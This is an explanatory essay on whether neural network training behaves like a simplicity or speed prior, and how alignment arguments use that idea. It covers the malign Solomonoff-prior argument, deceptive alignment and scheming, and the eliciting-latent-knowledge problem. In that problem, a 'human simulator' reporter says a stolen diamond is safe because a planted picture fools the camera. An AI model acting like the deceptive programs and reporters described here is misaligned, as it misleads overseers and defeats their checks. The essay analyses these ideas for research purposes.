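# Neural network training as a simplicity prior in alignment arguments

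## Priors over programs, and what it means to say that training has one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Matching the examples does not determine what the network will do on inputs unlike them, and much of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, consists of predicting this. Many of these predictions assume that, of all the programs that would fit the training data, training finds the shortest or the fastest. Alignment writers then say that training has a simplicity prior or a speed prior, respectively. The idea of a prior over programs comes from a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and it is not at all clear that the theory describes what networks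 do.

To see why anyone needs such an assumption, start with the training itself. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. For a network f with weights w and n examples, each an input x with a correct output y, it is an average of the separate errors:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ error(f(x; w), y)

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights slightly downhill, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. The data affect training only through the loss, so if two settings of the weights both bring the loss to zero, the slope is zero at both and nothing in the data favors one over the other.

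There are usually a great many such ties. Suppose each input to a task consists of seven yes-or-no values, and the answer is also yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs. If the training set covers 100 of them, the other 28 answers are free, so 2^28 functions, about 268 million, agree on every training example but differ from one another on the remaining inputs. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, treat this kind of learning and call the problem underspecified, because without some inductive bias there is no basis for a prediction on the unseen inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. Alignment writers use the term in the same way. In *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, for example, the inductive biases determine which model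 training will produce among those with the same level of performance.

Every learning method needs a prior. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) restates the "no free lunch" lesson of machine learning theory that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, which lead it to succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. So the open question about neural networks is which bias they have.

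### Length, running time and gates

The oldest precise proposal measures a rule by the program that computes it. Fix a programming language, or more formally a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program. The description length of a function f is the number of bits in the shortest program for it:

K(f) = min { |p| : program p computes f on U }

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Textbooks call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity.

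A prior uses the lengths of programs to assign each one a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then multiplies that probability by how well the program predicted the data. If two programs reproduce the data exactly, this second factor is the same for both, so the odds between them don't change. A prior is therefore one way to express an inductive bias numerically.

Solomonoff's prior comes from feeding a universal machine with coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of |p| bits is 2^(−|p|), so the chance that the machine prints something starting with the data x is

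M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

If two functions fit the same training data, and their shortest programs are 1,000 and 1,010 bits long, their weights are 2^(−1000) and 2^(−1010). The prior then favors the function with the shorter program by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, for a difference of ten bits, which is a little more than one typed character. Simplicity arguments get their force from this steepness, because if training really works this way, a small advantage in length makes the result nearly certain.

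M can't be computed, because some programs run forever and no general method exists for telling which. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative, based, as he put it in *The New AI*, on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) illustrates it with a monkey typing at random. The monkey must type a limit on the running time before it types the program, and if the program exceeds the limit, the output is empty. Long computations therefore require extra keystrokes even when the program itself is short.

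The version that matches the arithmetic of most alignment arguments comes from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. It charges each program its length plus the logarithm of its running time t, a cost that the computer scientist Leonid Levin had introduced earlier:

cost(p) = |p| + log2 t(p), which gives the prior S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p)

Under this prior, all the outputs that no program can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. An extra bit of program length carries the same penalty as a doubling of running time.

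Suppose the 1,010-bit program from the earlier example finishes in 2^10 steps and the 1,000-bit program takes 2^30. Length plus the base-2 logarithm of running time is then 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 bits for the shorter program and 1,010 + 10 = 1,020 for the longer one. The 10-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the longer program, reversing the earlier result. (This assumes that neither function has another program with a lower total.) The result depends on how length is weighted against running time. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's original prior equals, up to a constant factor, a sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p), so it counts length twice. On that scale both programs total 2,030 bits, and neither is favored.

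A third kind of prior drops programs in favor of Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates without loops. Each gate does its work once, so every step of computation costs size, and a loop that a program states in a few bits has to appear in the circuit unrolled. Wyeth and Sturtivant build theirs from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Their construction picks a number of gates g with probability 2^(−(g+1)) and then picks evenly among all circuits of that size. If N(g) is the number of circuits with g gates, a single circuit gets the weight

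2^(−(g+1)) / N(g)

and the prior probability of a function is the total weight of all the circuits that compute it. The division by N(g) is necessary because N(g) grows factorially. If each circuit simply got 2^(−g), the weights would add up to infinity. The construction has no halting problem, since a circuit always produces its answer in time proportional to its number of gates.

The example's figures do not determine which of the two functions this prior would favor. Unrolling the program's 2^30 steps gives an enormous circuit, but a small circuit that looks nothing like the program may compute the same function.

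Alignment writing often uses "speed prior" for this whole family. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), applies the term to mixtures of circuit size and circuit depth as well as to mixtures of running time and program length. Hubinger points out that running time alone does not yield a probability distribution, so a time penalty on programs must be combined with a length penalty, and someone has to choose how to weight the two. He adds that a penalty on circuit size needs no separate length penalty, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length.

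### The choice of reference language

All lengths so far are lengths in some particular language. Suppose we move from language A to language B. Any program written in A will run in B if we put an interpreter for A in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed size, say 50 bits. So no function's description length rises by more than 50 bits. This is the invariance theorem, the usual reason for not worrying about the choice of language.

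If B could express these functions only by running their A programs through the interpreter, every length would rise by the same 50 bits and the ranking would not change. But B may have a shorter way to write one of them. Suppose the function with the 1,000-bit program has no shortcut in B and takes 1,050 bits, while the other uses an operation built into B and shrinks from 1,010 bits to 990. The second function is now shorter by 60 bits. A 10-bit lead is safe from any such reversal only if the interpreters for A in B and for B in A total no more than 10 bits, and interpreters for practical programming languages take thousands of bits.

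Sterkenburg notes that, under the theorem, the complexities per symbol on any two fixed machines converge as the data grows. But if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything". Alignment arguments are of the second type, since they compare a few specific programs whose lengths may differ by a handful of bits. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) makes a milder version of the same complaint in *Scheming AIs*, where he writes that discussions often dismiss the constant and that it is unclear to him when this is legitimate. He often works instead with the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm, which at least removes the arbitrary programming language.

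Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has a simplicity bias. Unless we specify a description language, then, "training favors simple functions" is true of every learning method and predicts nothing. Using circuits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Wyeth and Sturtivant need no universal machine, and converting from NAND to other standard gates is straightforward, but they still choose the probabilities over circuit sizes freely, and they compare this to choosing a machine.

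### Three readings of the claim

Even after choosing a programming language, we still need to say what it means for training to have a prior over programs. Programs vary in length and running time, whereas a standard network has a fixed number of weights and, as *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) acknowledges, runs for a fixed number of layers. A preference among programs would have to appear in the weights or in how training changes them. Writers make three quite different claims about where it appears, and often shift from one to another.

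**The initialization reading** concerns the network before training. Training starts from random weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. On this reading, the probability P(f) that a random setting computes a function f is larger for simpler functions. Sterkenburg describes experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on networks that compute Boolean functions, in which P(f) roughly follows 2^(−K), with a file-compression measure standing in for the uncomputable description length K. He finds the result interesting but objects to treating that measure as a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior. The result identifies a bias that matches one type of compression, and which data suit that bias still has to be determined.

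A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that likelihood under the initialization distribution is the prior that matters most for networks, ahead of speed or program length. That may be right, but P(f) describes untrained networks. Applying it to trained networks requires assuming that gradient descent finds each function that fits the training data about as often as that function appears among randomly sampled networks that fit the data.

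**The selection reading** is the claim that training ends at a simpler function among those that fit the data. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* adopts this reading by explicitly assuming that, of two programs with equal performance, training will usually pick the one the prior favors. The selection reading follows from the initialization reading and the extra premise about sampling, but it could also be true without them. Training might pull toward simple functions from a starting point that had no such preference, for instance because the developers add a penalty on large weights. The selection reading could also be false when P(f) is strongly skewed, because gradient descent might lead away from the functions P(f) favors. Wyeth and Sturtivant believe that deep learning is a search over circuits, but they leave it to experiment to determine whether it samples functions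 in line with their circuit prior.

The selection reading also comes in two strengths. In the strong form, training always returns the shortest fitting program. In the weaker form, it returns each fitting program with a probability proportional to 2^(−length). The difference hardly matters for the pair in the example, since training returns the 1,000-bit program either always or 1,024 times in 1,025. It matters a great deal once there are more candidates. If 1,024 different programs of 1,010 bits fit the data, training in the weaker form is exactly as likely to return one of them as the single 1,000-bit program, while in the strong form it never returns any of them.

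**The capacity reading**, which Carlsmith finds most compelling, starts from the fact that a network has a limited number of weights and many things to learn. Suppose two internal mechanisms do the same job equally well, one with 40,000 weights and the other with 50,000. A network that uses the smaller one has 10,000 weights left for something else, such as recalling rare facts, which lowers its loss on other examples. Gradient descent therefore favors the smaller mechanism simply because the network as a whole performs better with it.

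Strictly speaking, this pressure is not an inductive bias, because the two mechanisms do equally well on their own task but the two complete networks do not fit the training data equally well. The pressure also acts on the number of weights a mechanism uses, which tracks program length only to the extent that mechanisms with short code also need few weights. It exists only while weights are scarce. Freeing 10,000 weights does not help a network that has spare capacity and has already brought its loss as low as it can go. The initialization and selection readings are about networks with spare capacity, where many functions fit the data equally well and something else has to determine which one training finds. An experiment on a small task with an oversized network can therefore test those two readings, but it has little bearing on a large language model that is still short of capacity.

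## How alignment writers came to picture training as an ideal inductor

Alignment writers who treat training as inference under a prior usually have an idealized inductor in mind. It considers every program at once, gives each a fixed prior weight, discards those that don't fit the data and predicts with the rest. Gradient descent instead keeps a single setting of the network's parameters and changes it a little at a time, so what it finds may depend on where it started and what it learned first. The idealization ignores this step-by-step process. It came into alignment writing from a theory of the best possible predictor, and the people who developed that theory were not writing about neural networks.

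### An ideal predictor

Solomonoff wanted a predictor that would succeed on any pattern a computer could generate. His prior does this for a simple reason, which Sterkenburg sets out. Write the prior as a weighted sum over all the predictors μ1, μ2, ... that a program can specify, so that M(x) = Σ w(i) μi(x). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(x) ≥ w(i) μi(x), and taking negative logarithms gives

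−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 μi(x) − log2 w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, in bits, in predicting x. No matter how long x is, this exceeds the total loss of any single predictor i by at most −log2 w(i). For example, if a predictor has a 1,000-bit program and weight 2^(−1000), the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor, or an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

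This guarantee helps explain why Solomonoff regarded his prior as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extended the ideal from predicting to acting. It is an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions with a prior of Solomonoff's type and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run either one, and Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe the exhaustive search over hypotheses as the main practical barrier.

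Up to this point nobody had assumed anything about real training. The ideal describes a learner with unlimited computation, and people hoped that practical methods would come closer to it as they improved. Sterkenburg thinks this hope has very little content, because for any learning method that runs on a computer, one can choose a universal machine and a time limit under which the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. And any computable approximation loses the guarantee of success on all computable patterns, which was why people admired Solomonoff induction in the first place.

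### The malign-prior argument

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign", meaning that agents with aims of their own could end up controlling its predictions. His argument concerned the prior in the abstract, with no limit on computation. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a fuller account.

Suppose we use the prior to predict what a certain person will type next. Many programs reproduce the typing so far. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. Only a program's length counts, and the program that simulates the universe may be shorter than the one that simulates the Earth, because the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to write down than the present state of a planet. Other programs simulate a different universe, whose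 inhabitants simulate ours and write out what the person types.

Xu argues that a program of this last kind could be very short. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers who compete to write short code have implemented it in 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads off one cell at long intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes. He puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess based on an eight-by-eight square of cells, and nobody has shown that such a small pattern grows into anything intelligent. By comparison, he thinks the data available to someone making an important decision with the prior would contain at least a million bytes of information.

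The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that programs containing them have significant weight in the prior, so that what they do at certain places in their world affects the predictions of anyone, anywhere, who uses it. If a user is about to make a decision the inhabitants care about, such as which program to write and run next, the inhabitants have a motive to interfere. They would produce correct predictions for as long as necessary, then a false one when the user makes that decision.

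Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly at first and misleads later need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the program contains only a world and a rule for reading predictions from it. The agents who evolve in that world devise the plan to mislead, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

Whether the agents win depends on a comparison between two sums:

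honest program: bits for our physics + bits to pick out this person's keyboard

agents' program: bits for their physics + bits for their output channel + log2(1/q)

Here the output channel is the place in the agents' world that the program reads, and q is the share of their broadcasts that matches our data so far. Xu argues that the agents can raise q a good deal by ignoring everyone they have no reason to influence. Perhaps one world in a million, or one in a billion, uses a version of the prior in which the agents' universe is especially short to describe, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those worlds saves the agents 20 to 30 bits, and concentrating on those decisions saves about 10 more, for a combined factor of between a billion and a trillion. The honest program saves nothing this way, because it has to pick out one keyboard from everything in the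 universe whether or not anything important depends on it.

These are rough guesses about two of the quantities. The other terms are just as uncertain, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

### Objections and replies

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 related to the dispute. Much of the disagreement is about what the agents could know and do.

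The agents would have to know, for instance, which part of their world the program reads. Christiano addressed this in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, with a story in which our descendants are the agents. They discover that physics matches a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with 22 states, and suspect that they exist inside somebody's prior. They decide to attempt an escape with a probability of 1%, which lowers the weight of the attempt by only about 7 bits. Then they build enormous numbers of cameras, push matter into star-sized clumps and run extreme physics experiments. They hope the machine reads out one of these, but they never find out whether it worked.

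A critic in the same discussion objected that the agents would be guessing blindly. In the critic's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, each of which can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing the agents can observe favors one possibility over another, so being clever would not help them guess. Christiano replied that most output rules produce garbage, and that a rule for reading one particular camera on Earth is strange and complicated too. The agents can work on many channels at once and choose the ones that short rules would read, whereas whoever built the camera was not trying to make it readable by a short rule.

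I think of this reply as a point about the two sums, and it is a fair one:

 both programs have to pay for an odd way of reading data out of a world. The reply does not settle how large the difference is. Christiano grants that the camera comes earlier in history and from a less crowded world, which makes it easier to pick out, but he considers these effects tiny.

Another difficulty is that the prior does not count running time, but the agents would need real computing resources to simulate other worlds and learn who uses the prior and for what. Xu answers that they can spread this computation over many targets, and that some universes may have computing power to spare. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raised a deeper form of the problem. The prior is uncomputable, while the agents live inside programs, so the argument works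 only if understanding the prior well enough to exploit it takes much less computing power than using it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of problems that some algorithm solves, but no algorithm computes this prior exactly, so the agents would have to manage with partial knowledge of it.

Running time also matters when using such a prior in practice. Schmidhuber (2002) had already complained that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute. If the prior penalizes each doubling of running time by one bit, a universe that needs 2^300 steps before anyone in it can broadcast loses 300 bits. This far outweighs the 30 to 40 bits the agents save by choosing their targets, unless the honest program is nearly as slow. Xu accepts that a speed penalty might weaken the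 agents, but he thinks a universe with very fast agents could still dominate. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, argues that a predictor does not have to simulate the agents, since it can infer in general terms what they would do. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubted a similar claim, asking whether an abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens.

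Another reviewer of Xu's post pointed to Solomonoff's guarantee that if an honest 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the mixture can lose at most 1,000 bits in total. It loses about 20 bits each time it gives the true outcome a chance of one in a million, so it can make at most 50 mistakes that bad. The reviewer argued that with enough data before the first important question, the agents must lose their influence, unless the world reacts to the predictor's outputs, in which case the guarantee does not hold. A commenter replied that the agents could behave well until a decision on which no feedback arrives. The bound allows this because it limits the number of mistakes but not the damage each one does. The commenter still agreed that the problem is "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases".

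Agents with opposed aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could account for most of the influence on a given decision. Another reviewer was unconvinced by the whole exchange because it uses only words to address a question of quantity, namely how many universes of interested agents there are, among programs of a given length, for each user of the prior. None of the standard objections and replies includes a serious estimate of this number.

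Some later writers have looked for a version of the argument that depends less on Solomonoff's formula. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts, though he kept many reservations. A commenter replied that any machine we could build would only approximate Solomonoff induction, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, considers the part about Solomonoff induction "not particularly load-bearing". Kosoy thinks the danger extends to speed priors and neural networks, provided the system favors simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and can reason about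 possible simulators.

These versions may be more robust, but they describe what a very capable reasoner would come to believe. They don't help much in predicting which of several programs gradient descent will find.

### From programs to networks

Alignment writers extended the argument to neural networks mostly in 2019 and 2020. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, placed the agent inside the network itself rather than in a simulated universe. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, credit it with the modern idea of scheming and quote its description of a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper assumed that training is biased toward compact policies. A short search procedure can replace a long list of responses, so such a bias would favor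 networks that learn to search.

Hubinger's 2019 posts on double descent applied the same idea to very large networks, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Double descent is the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. In 2020, posts by Chris Mingard and Joar Skalse brought the claim that networks are "kind of Bayesian" into alignment writing. This claim combines the initialization reading with its premise about sampling. Mingard and colleagues later openly drew the parallel with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg reports that they see a qualitative similarity, since both kinds of learner include every hypothesis in principle and exponentially favor simpler ones.

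Christiano extended his argument to networks in the same year. An example from Xu illustrates his reasoning. In a hypothetical version of the programming language Python, the programmer must type every character ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs any text it receives as a program. For nearly any task, the shortest program in the awkward language therefore types exec ten times over and hands the rest to ordinary Python. Any safety feature of the awkward language is lost, because ordinary Python runs most of the program. Christiano worried that a network's built-in prior is also poor, and that training will find a component that reasons with a better one. If that component pursues a goal, it may predict well only while doing so serves the goal. He had a similar worry about questions in ordinary language, which the later report on eliciting latent knowledge takes up.

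He made the argument about universal priors to keep it simple, and expected it to apply equally well to neural networks, though he thought it unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. Much of the argument cannot apply literally to networks, because Solomonoff's prior includes programs that run for the lifetime of a universe, which no network of fixed depth could do. But a network could still learn a component that does the task better than the bias that selected it. For that to happen, the component must be easy to encode in weights, and gradient descent must be able to reach it in small steps. Showing that the component can be written as a short program would not establish either condition.

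### Why reason about an idealization at all

Belrose and Pope think this history counts against the worry about scheming. They say the literature seems to have been inspired by Christiano's speculations about malign agents in Solomonoff induction, a model that nobody can physically build, and that "neural nets look nothing like this". They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

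The origin of an idea does not show that it is false, and Belrose and Pope's criticism does not cover every argument for scheming. Carlsmith replied under their essay that his report also discusses two arguments that take the path of training into account. But Belrose and Pope are right that a result about Solomonoff's prior is not evidence about networks until someone shows how the two are connected.

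Hubinger replied, in the discussion of the essay, that his case does not depend on Solomonoff induction in particular. He agreed that Solomonoff induction is obviously wrong in many ways as a model of deep learning, so he argued for replacing it with the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about. He tried to reason along these lines in his 2022 analysis of deceptive alignment.

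Belrose answered that better candidates already exist. Two come from the mathematics of actual networks. A neural network Gaussian process describes the functions that a randomly initialized network computes when its layers are extremely wide, and the neural tangent kernel approximates how such a network changes during training. Hubinger welcomed the suggestion but said it is very hard to get from low-level properties like these to high-level ones such as deception. Belrose challenged him to produce an argument for scheming from a Gaussian process and said she had never seen one.

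Both of them have a point. A prior over programs makes it possible to ask whether a deceptive program is shorter than an honest one, while with a Gaussian process it is not clear how to pose the question. But being easier to reason about is only a reason to use the program prior in a calculation. It doesn't support the result unless the idealized prior and the real bias of training agree about the programs in question. Lucius Bushnaq's later theorems, which relate a network's weights to program length, are one attempt to establish part of that agreement.

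## Eliciting latent knowledge: honest answers against predicted human answers

Alignment writers have compared in detail a program that answers questions truthfully with one that answers them as a person would. The two agree whenever the person is right. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to learn the truthful program. This is called the ELK problem, after the title's initials.

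### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch the room through a camera. The system has a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera will record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the room in front of the lens, which would make the video look just as good.

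To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to infer that the picture will be there, so its internal calculations must contain the information people need somewhere. Christiano and colleagues want to extract it with a reporter, a second output module that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People label the cases they understand, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter to match those labels. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in the cases they don't understand.

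At least two reporters would match the labels. Suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable accordingly. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief carries the diamond out in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief first puts up a perfect picture, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

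Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network would be much messier than a Bayes net. They think the mess is unlikely to make honesty any easier to train, so a method should at least work on a Bayes net.

The labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A person can label a case correctly only by believing the truth about it, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answer and have the same loss. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues worry more about the equal loss on correct labels than about the mistakes, which they think they can keep rare enough, for example by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable.

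Christiano and colleagues looked for better labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws, and an operator tries to fool a colleague. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the colleague checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. If the operator writes the label, a reporter that simulates the colleague gets it wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the problem would remain because gradient descent may learn facts about the world more efficiently than any assistant can explain them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels would not be enough and that something in the training itself has to favor the direct translator.

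### Which reporter is shorter?

Write W for the predictor's model of the world and K(r | W) for the number of bits it takes to specify a reporter r once W is available. A length prior of Solomonoff's type then favors the human simulator over the direct translator by

2^(K(translator | W) − K(simulator | W)) to 1

Christiano had argued earlier in 2021 that this exponent is probably positive. A good model of a world with people in it already includes the people who write the labels, so the simulator only has to point to where in the model their answers come out. The translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human language, and languages contain a lot of arbitrary detail that no short rule generates. Christiano's purely illustrative figures were 1,000 bits for the simulator and 10,000 for the translator, which would make the odds against honesty 2^9000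 to 1.

But the translator could also reuse parts of W, since a model of people includes information about how they use words. Hubinger made this point in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up to Christiano's argument. He thought it very plausible that this reuse would recover all the extra bits, making the translator and the simulator equally complex. He also described two cases where it wouldn't. The predictor might model people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meaning of a word. Or it might model their reasoning at a higher level, including their biases, and the simplest way to reuse that model would copy the biases as well. The supposed translator would then make the same mistakes as the simulator.

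Christiano and colleagues later dropped the assumption that the reporter shares anything with the predictor. The human simulator then has its own model of human reasoning, whose complexity stays fixed however large the predictor becomes, while the translator's complexity can keep growing with the predictor.

They illustrate this with people in a Game of Life universe who perceive only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The people recognize a few kinds of object by how the counts change: one kind stays still, another flickers, and another moves diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. To simulate the people, a reporter needs the rules by which the objects behave, and those rules are about equally long whether an object consists of fifty cells or fifty million. To translate the predictor's cells into these objects, it needs the exact pattern of cells that makes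 up each one. If the objects are big enough, the patterns take more bits to specify than the rules.

The example shows that honest translation can be longer, not that it usually is. It also assumes that a pattern with more cells takes proportionally more bits, which is false for any large pattern that a short program can generate. And Christiano and colleagues concede that the number of physical layers between atoms and people could not keep growing. Their better evidence is that researchers recognize only some of the structures inside existing language models, so a full translation of the rest might well be long.

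### Making the honest answerer pay for itself

In 2021, Christiano proposed changing the prior to cancel the simulator's advantage. He noticed that the honest model's description encodes the same information twice, first in a model of humans, who use language correctly, and then in a translator that also has to use language correctly. If the translator came first, it could help specify the humans, so the bits used to describe it would not be wasted.

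The construction trains one network with two answering modules, or heads. One head is meant to answer honestly and the other to predict what a human would answer. The prior generates the network in two stages. It first draws both heads and a part of the world model that excludes everything about how humans answer questions. It then fills in the rest at random, and repeats this second stage until the two heads agree on every training question.

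Suppose, again using Christiano's illustrative numbers, that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, and that half of it belongs to each stage. The first stage takes N/2 bits for its half of the model and 11,000 for the two heads. Without the agreement condition, the second stage would take another N/2, for a total of N + 11,000, which is worse than either head alone.

The condition gives a discount. Suppose that only one in 2^10,000 of the ways to fill in the second stage produces humans whose answers match the honest head. Starting over until the heads agree makes each of these 2^10,000 times as probable as before, exactly as if it were 10,000 bits shorter. The totals become

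both heads: (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

human simulator alone: N + 1,000

The discount equals the complexity of the honest head only because Christiano assumes that a random human model uses language correctly about as rarely as a random head does. He also thought the discount could never exceed that complexity, since the network could force agreement by making one head a copy of the other. Honest answering could therefore at best tie with predicting human answers on simplicity.

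An ordinary length prior could in principle achieve the same reduction in length by picking a program that contains the honest head and an instruction to search for a human model that agrees with it. Such a program is short, but it would have to repeat an enormous search every time it ran. Christiano's construction does the search once, during training.

To break the tie, Christiano added a second, more careful way of labeling, done with help from AI systems, which catches some mistakes in the ordinary labels. A head that predicts the ordinary labels now fails on those examples. A head that predicts the careful labels fits them, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits, because the careful process is harder to model. The network with an honest head and an ordinary simulator still takes N + 1,000 bits, while a network that uses only the careful simulator takes N + 2,000. The honest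 network is therefore 1,000 bits shorter, under what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions".

Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and looked for cheaper dishonest networks that the new prior would favor instead. He found several.

The most damaging objection to the original version is that a network need not use the condition to make its two heads agree. A dishonest network could instead require its world model to predict one half of each training input from the other half. This condition is so strong that it specifies much of the world model without additional bits, probably including how people talk. An honest network could impose both conditions, but once the prediction condition has settled how people talk, requiring the heads to agree rules out very little and saves few bits. The same problem arises with other useful conditions that overlap with agreement.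 Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that logical consistency already narrows down the human models so far that one in 2^7,000 of those left agrees with the honest head. The honest head still adds 10,000 bits, but requiring agreement now saves only 7,000.

Hubinger responded to the attack on training inputs by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition carries no information about the training data. But humans can't give correct answers about every possible input, so the repaired condition has to exempt questions they would not understand. The second stage can then fill in a model of humans who understand nothing, which exempts every question. The heads pass the check trivially, and because passing is no longer rare, the discount disappears. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to the repaired version. He suggested checking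 agreement only on basic facts about the world, if someone could define these without referring to the human model.

Other problems have partial solutions. The second stage might save bits by selecting humans who never bring about complicated situations, such as living for a million years, so that the model need not specify what they would do there. A more elaborate sampling procedure doubles the number of bits this trick requires, which is enough to rule out the milder cases. Christiano's arithmetic also assumes that it takes no bits to decide which parts of the network belong to which stage. Hubinger had no satisfactory answer to this problem, but he pointed out that the number of bits depends on how one models a network's bias toward simplicity, because one common measure of the size of the weights favors an even split between the stages and another does not. The proposal thus depends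 on details of the real bias of training that nobody had measured.

### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues took a more direct approach a few months later. Leave the predictor alone, and train the reporter to minimize

loss on the labeled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The two reporters have the same loss, so the one with the lower penalty wins. The task is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

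A penalty on the reporter's complexity does not always favor the translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions, but the Game of Life example shows that these definitions can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor grows. Asking the reporter only a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, makes the translator much smaller but does not rule out the counterexample.

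The case for the translator is stronger when training penalizes computation time. The translator can look up an answer in work the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to reason through the human's net from scratch. This advantage shrinks when the predictor is very large, because even a lookup in a net with 10^13 variables may mean visiting a great many of them. But the simulator's work may grow as well. It can't do perfect inference (nobody can deduce the contents of an encrypted message), so it may keep benefiting from more computation, while the translator reuses the predictor's inference. This helps the translator only if the training questions are hard enough to reward the extra inference. A question about an encrypted message favors neither reporter, because neither can answer it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that gives the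 translator a lasting advantage, and they regarded this approach as more hopeful than anything they had tried before.

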